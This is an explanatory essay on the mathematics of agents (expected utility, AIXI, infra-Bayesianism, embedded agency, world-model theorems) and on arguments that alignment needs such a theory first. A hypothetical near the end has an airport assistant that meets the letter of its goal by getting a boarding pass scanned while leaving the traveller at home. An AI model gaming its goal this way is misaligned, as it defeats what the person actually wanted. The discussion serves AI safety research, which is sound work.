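On November 24 OpenAI published a proof of how far the Fourier transform can be improved in linear circuits, where each gate multiplies two values by fixed weights and adds the results. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that any such circuit for the transform needs at least a constant times n√(log n) gates. If a smaller circuit could compute the transform, its weights would split into a part from short paths through the circuit, in which few inputs affect each output, and a part from long paths, built from a few combinations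 of the inputs. The Fourier transform's weights don't split this way. OpenAI's paper also gives circuits that bring the exponent on the logarithm arbitrarily close to one half, but it's still open whether a circuit can match n√(log n) up to a constant factor.

The square root is a far bigger reduction than Yao and Liu's, but the two results count different things. Yao and Liu's total includes everything a single program does for inputs of any length, such as preparing the coefficients and looking up array entries. OpenAI's circuit count includes only gates, and each input length can have its own circuit. As with palindromes, the exact count depends on the model of computation.

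The number of operations needed for matrix multiplication now also has an upper and a lower limit. The school method for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ operations. OpenAI showed in October that the exponent can be brought as close to 9/4 as desired, and in November that it can't go lower. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, the minimum needed just to write down the answer. Kasanmascheff reports that Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove a limit above 2 at all.

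These were some of the biggest changes in the history of the subject, but they did not alter the definitions. Multiplication was already in P by the school method and is still there, and independent set is still NP-complete. The new and better bounds are stated in terms of the same kinds of machines and circuits as before.

### When the better method is slower

An algorithm with a good worst-case bound doesn't always make a good program. A widely used software library for large numbers relies heavily on the Schönhage–Strassen method, even though the running time of Harvey and van der Hoeven's method grows more slowly. *integer multiplication in nlogn time* (2019) explains that the newer method's estimates apply only to numbers with at least 2^(1729¹²) binary digits. The exponent alone is about 7 × 10³⁸, so nobody will ever write out such a number in full.

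Linear programming is a more striking case, because the bounds favoured the wrong method for problems of ordinary size. Solving a linear program means finding the best plan under constraints that are all simple sums, such as the cheapest diet with enough protein and vitamins. The possible plans form a solid with flat faces, and if a best plan exists, there is usually one at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better.

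In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty designed a slightly squashed n-dimensional cube on which the simplex method visits all 2ⁿ corners if it uses Dantzig's rule to choose each edge. With 50 variables, that is about a quadrillion corners.

Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, big enough to contain the solutions. If the centre breaks one of the constraints, that constraint rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the method draws a smaller ellipsoid around what is left. It repeats this until it finds a solution or the ellipsoid is too small to contain one.

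The ellipsoid method has clearly better worst-case growth than Dantzig's simplex method, but the simplex method is usually much faster in practice. With 100 variables, each step of the ellipsoid method shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by only about 0.5%, so halving the volume takes around 140 steps, and the method may have to halve it many times. The simplex method typically finishes in a number of steps that is a small multiple of the number of constraints, because real problems rarely resemble Klee and Minty's cube.

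Theorists later explained much of this. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed in the early 2000s that if small random errors disturb the numbers in any linear program, a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time on average. Interior-point methods, which Narendra Karmarkar introduced in 1984, have polynomial bounds and also compete with simplex in practice. So worst-case bounds were of some use as a guide, but Khachiyan's theorem, though correct, didn't establish which method would be faster for planning a diet. People still had to run the programs to find out.

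### Four meanings of "complete"

Someone who wants a theory of agency as complete as these two theories could be asking for any of four things.

| What "complete" could mean | Information theory | Complexity theory |
|---|---|---|
| Robust definitions, which survive reasonable changes to the setup | Yes: only entropy has the properties Shannon wanted in a measure of uncertainty | Yes for computable functions and largely for P, but not for exact step counts |
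| Proved limits on what any method can do | Yes for one sender and one receiver, but not in general for several | Some, such as the time hierarchy theorem, but P versus NP is open |
| A way to compare cases | Gap to capacity | Reductions and rates of growth |
| An answer to every question | No | No |

Complexity theory is only partly settled. Its definitions are fixed, but its central conjectured limit, that P does not equal NP, is unproven. Anyone who uses it as the model for a theory of agency must either accept a partly settled framework or deny that P versus NP is central, and few complexity theorists would deny that.

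The four things don't have to come at the same time either. In information theory, engineers need a proved limit, the channel's capacity, before they can measure how far a code falls short of it. Karp didn't need a proved limit to compare problems. Using definitions of P, NP and reductions, he could show that either all 21 of his problems can be solved in polynomial time or none can, without knowing which. A comparable result about alignment might be a proof that anyone who could build a corrigible agent could also build one that learns human values. People could use such a result long before they knew whether either was possible.

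Logicians use "complete" in yet another way. They call a set of axioms complete if, for every statement in its language, the axioms can prove either the statement or its negation. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms cannot be complete in this sense if it covers basic arithmetic and a computer could list it. Mathematicians have continued to prove theorems about whole numbers from incomplete axioms.

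This is not a reason to give up on a finished theory of agency. Any consistent axioms strong enough to describe arbitrary programs will leave some facts about programs unproved, including whether certain programs ever stop, and the same would go for axioms about agents that run arbitrary programs. But complexity theory has this limitation too, and it still has robust definitions and ways to compare problems. Gödel's theorem rules out an answer to every question, which the two model theories never had. (The "complete" in "NP-complete" is unrelated to all of this and means only that every problem in NP reduces to the problem in question.)

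### Wyeth's standards for a useful theory

Cole Wyeth has proposed three standards for judging whether a theory of intelligence is likely to be useful, and only one overlaps with the four meanings above.

He asks first for robust definitions, and gives the Turing machine as the best example. He also wants a theory's assumptions to fail gracefully. Linear algebra, for example, is useful partly because many things that aren't exactly linear are close to linear.

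Another standard, which he calls self-optimization, is that a system should be able to learn from experience whatever the theory leaves unspecified. In Bayesian probability, for example, people have to start with some beliefs before seeing any evidence, and the theory doesn't fully determine which. This often matters less than it seems to, because under suitable conditions people who start with different beliefs come to agree as they see more of the same evidence.

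Wyeth's remaining standard is continuous relaxation. He thinks a theory of intelligence is more likely to be useful if someone can turn it into a smooth problem, where many small adjustments each slightly improve the result, as in training neural networks. He expects this to be his most controversial standard. Complexity theory would do badly on it because Turing machines and formulas change in jumps, so the standard is a better test of whether a theory can help people build something than of whether it can help them compare things.

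Wyeth applies the standards to theories with different levels of ambition. Theories of how to choose the best action do fairly well and have already been useful in games and robotics. Theories of the best agent that someone could physically build, with limits on its computing power, do badly. The best program for one computer may not even run on another, so the answer, unlike Turing's definition, depends on arbitrary details of the setup.

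Wyeth also thinks there may be a trade-off between a theory's generality and its practical usefulness. Markov decision processes are a simple model of decisions in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken. He finds them less elegant and much more limited than the most general mathematical models of an ideal agent, but thinks they have probably been far more useful.

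None of Wyeth's standards requires an answer to every question. He doubts that some of the problems about agents that are part of the world they act in have precise solutions, and he is fairly confident that people can build the first aligned AI with general intelligence without finding all the solutions first. He admits that he may be biased, because he worries that the situation is hopeless if he is wrong.

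## How far the existing mathematics of agents reaches

Shannon showed that only entropy had the properties he wanted in a measure of uncertainty. The mathematics of agents has a similar result for expected utility, the quantity the airport assistant maximized, and most of the field builds on it. Researchers have had much more trouble working out where an agent's beliefs come from, how it should think when time is short, and how it can reason about a world that contains it.

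### What coherence theorems establish

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made four assumptions about a person choosing between gambles. The person can compare any two gambles. If the person prefers A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. If B lies between A and C in value, some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good as B. And if two gambles each have the same chance of turning into a third, the third makes no difference to which is better. They proved that anyone who fits these assumptions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The utility function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, which are as arbitrary as those of a temperature scale.

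The proof also provides a way to measure utility. The traveller assigned 100 to catching her flight by train and 0 to missing it by train. To find her utility for catching it by taxi, someone could offer her a gamble between those two outcomes instead, and ask how high the chance of catching the flight would have to be for her to accept. If 90% is just enough, the utility is 90.

Researchers call results like this coherence theorems because people who break the assumptions can defeat their own aims. Suppose a traveller prefers the train to the taxi, the taxi to the bus and the bus to the train, and will pay a dollar each time she swaps for something she prefers. She can swap a train ticket for a bus ticket, then for a taxi ride, then for the same train ticket, and end up with what she had at the start, minus three dollars.

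Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but in 1954 Leonard Savage derived both an agent's beliefs and its utilities from its choices. These theorems rule out very little behaviour on their own, because a utility function can assign high value to anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues note in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that Savage's approach might assign beliefs and goals even to a system that acts purely at random. The theorems also don't specify how an agent should learn.

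Kosoy treats the theorems as evidence for expected utility, but gives more weight to the large body of useful theory that rests on it, including control theory and game theory. Critics often attack the theorems' individual assumptions or point out that people behave irrationally, which she thinks misses the point. She would take an objection more seriously if it came with a better alternative or a specific problem that expected utility can't handle.

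### Building AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds a theory of learning to expected utility. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of m cycles without knowing in advance how its surroundings work.

AIXI's first ingredient is a simplicity prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations and rewards. Before observing anything, it gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program gets eight times the weight of a 13-bit one.

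AIXI next does a Bayesian update, discarding every program whose output conflicts with what has happened so far and keeping the relative weights of the others. It then plans by choosing the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life.

In a toy case, AIXI faces two buttons, and only two programs still fit its experience. In the first program, which is 4 bits long, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In the second, which is 6 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 3. AIXI weights the programs by 1/16 and 1/64, so it assigns the shorter one a probability of 80%.

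With one press left, the left button is worth 1 and the right button is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI presses left. With ten presses left, pressing left every time is worth 10. Trying the right button once is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2, because AIXI will then know which program is correct, so it tries the right button. AIXI doesn't need a separate rule for exploration, since it explores whenever it expects the information to gain it more reward than it gives up by exploring.

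Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^−ℓ(q)

The brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The last sum adds the weights of all programs q that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with a particular series of observations o and rewards r. AIXI multiplies this sum by the reward still to come in that series. The alternating max and Σ signs mean that AIXI picks the best action in each cycle and averages over the possible responses.

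AIXI is defined so that no agent gets more reward on average across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Another agent can still do better in a particular environment.

Hutter calls his AIXI theory "complete", but he means that the formula fully defines the agent once someone has chosen details such as the universal Turing machine U and the agent's lifetime. AIXI does worse on the other standards suggested by information theory and complexity theory, which are robust definitions, proved limits, a way to compare cases and an answer to every question.

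### How much depends on the choice of machine

Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score, so it looks like the counterpart of channel capacity, an upper limit against which people could measure other agents.

But the length of a program depends on the language, which here is set by the choice of U. For pure prediction the choice hardly matters, because a predictor with Solomonoff's prior makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, and changing U changes that number by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no such guarantee against a bad choice of U.

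They constructed a prior they call dogmatic. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and U is such that AIXI starts out 99% sure of a strange world. This world behaves normally as long as AIXI follows one fixed policy, such as always taking the bus, but if AIXI ever does anything else, it will never receive any reward again. Any other action is therefore worth at most about 0.0099, so AIXI takes the bus as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. The strange world and the normal one look the same to an agent that always takes the bus, so AIXI never learns that its belief is false.

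A predictor can't get stuck like this because it sees the evidence whatever it predicts, while an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter proved that such a prior exists for every computable policy. Under a different U, AIXI's intelligence score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy's score can be arbitrarily close to the maximum. Researchers had also shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This result seemed not to depend on U, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all computable ones, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other policies there.

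"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is a relative theory because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. In this it differs seriously from Turing's definition of computation, which gives the same computable functions whether the machine has one tape or two. Adding exploration to AIXI makes the problem less severe, but exploration can be dangerous where mistakes are permanent.

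### Kosoy's list: computing limits and guarantees

Kosoy starts her own research from AIXI and lists five problems with it as a theory of agents.

The most obvious problem with AIXI is that no computer can run it. Hutter describes it as limit-computable, which means a program could keep revising its answer until the answer was right, but there might be no way to tell when that had happened. He also defined AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. AIXItl is computable but far too slow to be practical, and like AIXI it depends on the prior. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

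Researchers have built rough approximations, one of which learned Pac-Man, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules in advance. Theorists also know how to approach the best possible behaviour in a reasonable amount of time in simple environments with few states. But a model of only 30 objects, each with 10 possible conditions, has 10³⁰ states. Kosoy wants a prior that is rich enough to describe the real world and still leaves the agent with a manageable amount of computation.

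*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes training a large model to predict internet text as a limited approximation to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, one that improves with scale. Kosoy likewise finds it plausible that deep learning has found a suitable prior. But the paper, which Hutter co-wrote, calls the arguments for pushing today's methods to superintelligence neither complete nor conclusive. It compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for building a modern engine.

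Kosoy's next problem is that AIXI does best on average over its prior, but someone who relies on an agent wants a guarantee that it will do well in its actual environment. Learning theorists usually state such guarantees in terms of regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy for its environment. They want the average regret per step to shrink toward zero as the learner gains experience.

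#### The trap

Suppose an agent must press button A or button B once and cannot undo the choice. In one world, A brings a reward of −1 at every later step and B brings +1. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in.

An agent that presses A with probability p has an average regret of 2p per step in the first world and 2(1 − p) in the other. These add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. After 1,000 steps, the agent's expected regret is at least 1,000 in one of the two worlds, however clever it is and whatever it learns later.

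AIXI still presses whichever button looks better under its prior, but that choice can't come with a guarantee of low regret. Kosoy blames the usual form of guarantee for this, not the agent. Theorists often avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can always return to any earlier situation. That assumption is hard to defend when the environment includes other agents, because they remember what happened.

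#### The password

Ruling out traps isn't enough. For example, a terminal might accept a password of 20 binary digits. The agent can start again after a wrong password, so no mistake is permanent. Once it enters the right one, it can earn a reward of 1 at every step indefinitely.

Describing the environment takes only a few simple rules and 20 bits for the password. An agent that knew the password could enter it in 20 steps. Without it, an agent can't do better than try the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible passwords one by one, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average, or 10.5 million keystrokes. Ten more digits would add only 10 bits to the description but would multiply the number of attempts by 1,024. Regret can therefore grow much faster than the length of the description and the time needed to get from one state to another.

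Kosoy again thinks the problem lies in the guarantee. The password is random, so no learner could infer it from a pattern. She hopes for bounds that distinguish structure, which an agent can be expected to learn quickly, from random detail. She has suggested what such a bound might look like but has not proved one.

#### A world outside the agent's hypotheses

Most guarantees also assume that the true environment is one of those the agent considers, but a real agent is much smaller than the world and can't hold a complete description of it. AIXI fails this condition too if it meets a copy of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI isn't one of them. Ordinary agents face the problem as an endless loop, in which Alice simulates Bob, who simulates Alice.

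### Kosoy's list: goals, place in the world and recognition

AIXI's goal concerns only its inputs, because its reward is one of them. Kosoy points out that an agent's goal might instead concern something it can't observe directly, such as how many people have malaria. The airport assistant's goal should be to get the traveller onto the plane, not just to receive a message that she is on it. A theory of agents should let us state such goals and work out what happens to them when the agent's picture of the world changes.

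Kosoy also objects that AIXI privileges its own point of view. AIXI measures the simplicity of a theory by the length of the shortest program that could produce AIXI's observations, whereas physicists call a theory simple when its equations for particles and fields are short. A program that predicts the colour of every point in a person's visual field would be far more complicated than those equations, because it must also specify where that person is.

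The remaining problem is to recognize agents and their goals from the outside. A goal that fits a system's behavior is too easy to find. Any system, even a rock, perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what it does, so it would count as an ideal agent if fit were the only test.

Kosoy's proposed solution scores a system by comparing two lengths. One is the length of the shortest program that achieves a goal at least as well as the system does, and the other is the length of a description of the goal and the prior. The goal of winning at chess has a short description, but a program that wins as often as a strong player may have to be long, so the player gets a high score. The goal of doing exactly what a certain program does has a description about as long as the program itself, so the program's score for that goal is about zero.

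Few theorems support this definition so far. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour essentially determines its utility function. A reader asked whether changing the utilities of situations the agent never enters could leave its behaviour the same. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested ways to repair it.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If a statement follows from what an agent already believes, the agent must be certain of it, even if the proof would take longer than the age of the universe. A real agent has to guess. For example, before anyone computes some distant digit of π, an agent can sensibly assign a 10% probability to that digit being a 7.

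In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues defined a standard for guesses about whether mathematical statements are true by treating probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true. A method of setting prices is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

"Logical Induction" proves that a computable logical inductor exists. The prices the inductor assigns to logical sentences converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. The inductor also learns patterns before it can prove them. For example, if no efficient strategy can predict the digits of π better than chance, it comes to assign a probability of about 10% to each possible value of a digit it can't yet compute.

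Logical induction is an advance on the problem of reasoning with limited computing power, and many desirable properties follow from its definition. But its guarantees concern the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. It also covers only an agent's beliefs, not how the agent should act on them.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can't describe their whole environment. Instead of one probability distribution, the agent works with a set of them, and it judges each action by its worst expected result within the set:

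E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], over all distributions μ in the set Ψ.

Suppose the airport assistant knows that the taxi's expected utility is 85, but the train's punctuality depends on an unpredictable strike and could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The assistant can compare worst cases without modeling the union's decisions. The train's worst case is 70, so the assistant takes the taxi. If it learned that the range was 88% to 95%, the train's worst case would be 88 and the assistant would take the train.

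In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) proved guarantees for learners of this kind. The learner doesn't know which set is correct, and the environment may choose from it differently each time, even in response to the learner's past actions. They measure regret against the best worst-case reward. Their upper and lower bounds don't match but are close enough to determine which classes of models an agent can learn with average regret that falls as a power of time.

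In one standard setting, a learner faces a series of short episodes in an environment with a limited number of states. The previous bound on total regret grew like T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes, and the newer bound grows like √T. For a million episodes, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring the other factors in the bounds. The newer work also improved the dependence on dimension in the simpler setting of Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024).

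Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows like √T. Their result also avoids the trap, because every episode gives the learner the same options. In May 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reported an advantage for agents of this type over conventional ones. The theory is designed for worst cases, so this result is encouraging but is little evidence of how the agents perform more generally.

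### Embedded agency

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) mostly describes gaps in the existing theory rather than filling them. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. AIXI is a good model of Alexei. Emmy is smaller than her world, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same material as everything around her.

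*Embedded Agency* describes a puzzle in which an agent's knowledge of itself can lead it to choose badly. The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. It might prove "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0", in which case it takes the $5.

Suppose such a proof exists. Then the agent takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of the statement is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By a theorem of Martin Löb, if someone can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, they can prove the statement. The agent therefore finds the proof, given enough time, and takes the $5.

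The agent's reasoning is valid at every step, but the agent lacks a good account of what would happen if it did something else. Uncertainty doesn't necessarily provide one. An agent that almost always turns left might believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then avoid turning right because it would expect to be damaged if it did.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world, which is to have it predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. People had usually assumed without proof that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter found that it can fail in a simple environment that repeats each action back to the agent. For certain sequences of actions, the agent never fully learns the pattern.

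If the agent rescales its probabilities so that they add up to one, it learns every environment without randomness. Nobody knows whether rescaling also works in random environments, or whether an agent that doesn't rescale would ever choose the actions that cause the failure.

Wyeth and Hutter are more enthusiastic about an approach from MIRI that uses reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, choosing at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. With such an oracle, AIXI-like agents can include one another among their hypotheses. A program can approximate a suitable oracle in the limit. But the agents still have unlimited computing power, and Kosoy objects that they all have to use the same oracle, as if someone had coordinated their designs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*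 extends AIXI in another way, to agents that reason about worlds containing other agents like themselves.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell have studied when two agents with different internal concepts can understand each other. This matters for goals about unobserved things, because the traveller's idea of "being on the plane" has to correspond to something in the assistant's model.

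If a biased coin is tossed 2,000 times and the tosses are split into two halves, someone who knows the coin's bias learns nothing more about one half by looking at the other. Either half is also enough to estimate the bias to within about three percentage points. Wentworth and Lorell call a quantity with both properties a natural latent.

The central theorem on natural latents concerns two agents that make the same predictions about the observations but explain them with different hidden quantities. If the first agent's quantity is a natural latent, and the second's accounts for everything the two halves of the observations have in common, then the second quantity determines the first, so the first can be translated into the second agent's terms. If these conditions hold only approximately, the result also holds approximately.

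The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular human concept is a natural latent. It also assumes that the agents agree in their predictions, but a highly capable AI might predict much better than people do. Someone would still have to find the relevant quantity inside a trained system.

### Agents that must contain a model of their world

Altair hoped to prove that agents that succeed widely enough must have a model of their surroundings. Richens and colleagues proved a version of this in 2025. They considered an agent that pursues whatever goal it is given, including goals that take many steps, and required only that its chance of success be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

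Their method resembles offering the airport assistant bets. Suppose someone asks it to make 100 train journeys and arrive in time either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action must commit it to one of the two. If trains arrive in time on 80% of days, a competent assistant commits to "more than k" when k is 60 and to "at most k" when k is 95. It switches at around 80, so someone who can't look inside it can still infer the 80% from its choices.

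For an agent that falls at most a fraction δ short of the best success rate on goals of up to n steps, this method recovers a transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about six percentage points when n = 101 and less than two when n = 1,001. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals.

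The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate effect of their next action, because such an agent can act perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities. The theorem also shows only that an observer can work out a model from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

The assumptions about the environment are strict. It must have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, the agent must see everything, and every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes the trap.

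*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of these conditions. Its version covers agents that can't see everything and agents that act partly at random, although the recovered model is less accurate for agents that act partly at random. For these agents, δ has to be less than one half, because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and we could learn nothing from its choices.

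The theorem proves a limit on a whole class of agents, whatever their design, and it came only six years after *Embedded Agency*. But the field has no comparable result for goals. A builder who recovered the assistant's whole model of the railway would still not know what the assistant would do with that model if nobody gave the assistant a goal.

In his 2025 essay *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency*, Richard Ngo argues for a theory that applies equally to an agent and to the smaller agents within it. Expected utility theory treats an agent as having a single goal, but a person, like a company, has parts with conflicting goals. If the agent adds up what the parts say they want, each part has a reason to exaggerate. Ngo suggests studying ways of making decisions that remove this incentive. The essay proposes what a theory should cover but doesn't yet provide one.

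### What is settled, partial and missing

Nobody has answered every question about agents, but the same is true of channels and algorithms, so the other three standards are more informative.

| Standard | Settled | Partial | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust definitions | Expected utility, given von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions | AIXI, which depends on the choice of universal machine; logical inductors, which cover beliefs but not actions | A definition of an agent that has limited computing power and is part of its world |
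| Proved limits | No learner can guarantee low regret in both trap worlds | Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds; the world-model theorems of Richens and colleagues and Cifuentes | The best that an agent with realistic computing power can do in a realistic world |
| A way to compare cases | Regret, for learners facing the same class of environments | Legg and Hutter's intelligence score, which depends on the machine; Kosoy's measure of agency, which has few theorems behind it | A scale for the agency and goals of actual AI systems |

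## The argument that a theory of agents must come first

Nobody has published a complete argument for putting a theory of agents first, so the four premises below combine claims that were made separately. Kosoy argues that people can't align what they don't understand, and that tests on current systems are a poor guide to future ones. Wentworth argues that researchers lack the right concepts. Altair and others have views about where theories come from.

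### Premise 1: An AI that people don't understand will be too weak or misaligned

People often ask Kosoy what a technical problem in her research, such as an agent that is smaller than its world, has to do with alignment. Her general answer, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, is a dilemma that applies to any aspect of agency researchers don't understand. An AI that lacks it is probably not capable enough to protect humanity, while an AI that has it, without anyone knowing why or how, is probably misaligned. She expects misalignment because "alignment is a small target", and builders who haven't accounted for a significant phenomenon are likely to miss that target.

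The claim about weakness depends on what Kosoy wants an aligned AI for. She told Petillo that a program that does nothing is harmless, so harmlessness alone can't be the goal. She wants an AI that can defend people against dangerous AIs others may build, and thinks this takes superhuman skill at modelling the world and planning far ahead. Someone who hopes to prevent those dangerous AIs by treaty could settle for a much less capable AI. Even an AI built for defence might not need every aspect of agency. For example, a system that finds and repairs security holes in software might do it very well without being able to reason about copies of itself.

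The step from "not understood" to "misaligned" is harder to judge. Kosoy calls the target small because human values are particular. People care about friendship, beauty and sex because of accidents in the evolution of one species on one planet, and most possible minds would care about other things. She adds Soares's observation that even a blind search tends to find capable agents eventually, as evolution did when it produced the human brain, but that nothing similar leads a search to human values.

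A small target isn't always hard to hit, though. Only a tiny fraction of possible pieces of metal will open a given front door, but a key-cutting machine can make one in a minute by tracing the original key, even if nobody in the shop knows how the lock works. So a lot depends on whether training gives an AI something similar to trace, and how closely the AI follows it.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues are optimistic that a system can learn people's intentions, an assumption based on the intuition that most humans can do this easily enough. Kosoy accepts that data from humans helps, but she worries that a complicated concept takes many examples to learn, and that a superhuman defender would have to apply it in situations far from any in its training. When she said this in late 2023, she added that language models weren't strongly superhuman in anything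 except breadth of knowledge. That is no longer true of mathematics, so models have already come some of the way toward the superhuman ability she was worried about. But a correct proof is no evidence either way about what the system that wrote it would do with more power.

Whether Kosoy's "probably" holds also depends on how many aspects of the AI are poorly understood. If there is only one, it must have more than a 50% chance of spoiling alignment for the AI to be probably misaligned. If there are ten, and their risks are independent, a 7% chance each is enough, because the chance that none of them spoils alignment is 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48. But assuming independence favours her conclusion. If testing and retraining catch most faults whatever their cause, the risks are correlated, and the overall risk might be little more than 7%.

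Some gaps also matter much more than others. If the builders of the airport assistant didn't understand how it decides which old bookings to forget, the traveller would hardly notice. It could matter far more if they didn't understand what happens to its goal when its picture of the world improves. Suppose it discovers that the airline counts a passenger as boarded once somebody scans her boarding pass. If the assistant was aiming at "boarded" in the airline's sense all along, it could now succeed by getting the pass scanned and leaving her at home. Kosoy allows for this difference by warning about "significant" phenomena. Her dilemma makes it plausible that some gaps could be fatal, but someone still has to work out which ones.

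Wyeth objects to a more general version of the premise. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2023), argued that people have to find out what determines a mind's effects before they can create powerful minds with effects they specify. In the discussion under *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth replied that it is often easier to design one thing that works predictably than to check whether an arbitrary thing works. His example was that no method can determine for every program whether it will stop, but it is easy to write a program that counts down from ten and stops at zero.

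Benson-Tilsen conceded that his claim was wrong as Wyeth had read it. He still thinks nobody can design even one such mind without understanding minds somewhat more generally, but says he doesn't know how much more. This claim is much weaker than saying a complete theory is needed.

Wyeth's comparison also has a weakness, because engineers train today's AI systems rather than writing them line by line. A trained network is more like an unfamiliar program than a countdown. Wyeth himself says that even agents with a good theoretical justification tend to become opaque as they run. His reply works best for people willing to design their AI around what they can prove.

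Kosoy is one of those people, so her view is closer to Wyeth's than her dilemma suggests. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, describes her method in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. She chooses properties that would make an AI safe, then looks for an algorithm she can prove has them.

One of Kosoy's designs deals with traps, or irreversible mistakes, by giving the AI a human partner who shares its keyboard. At each step the AI either presses a key or hands over to the human, and it hands over less often as it learns. Kosoy proved that the AI avoids traps and approaches the best possible performance, assuming that the human never falls into a trap and at least sometimes makes the best move.

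A proof like this moves the doubt to the assumptions, which people can examine. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where researchers design particular systems and show that they are secure if certain conjectures hold. Nobody has proved the conjectures, and some may be false, but cryptographers don't wait for a theory of every possible cipher before deciding which to use.

### Premise 2: Nobody can safely extrapolate from current systems without a theory

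AI companies test their systems and correct the faults they find. Kosoy told Petillo that this is too short-sighted, because people who follow a trend look one step ahead and can miss a cliff three steps away. A system might go through a phase transition, or engineers might switch to a completely different kind of algorithm. Earlier measurements would then no longer be a guide, and although trial and error can eventually deal with most faults, it can't deal with one that kills everybody.

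Boiling water is a simple example of a phase transition. Heating water from 20 to 99 °C makes it expand by about 4%. Over the next two degrees it boils, and the steam takes up about 1,600 times as much room. Somebody with only the earlier measurements would expect very little further expansion.

Kosoy contrasts AI with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. Without that explanation, she says, scientists would have only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, and people could argue forever about whether something else was causing the warming. She thinks the debate about AI is in that state.

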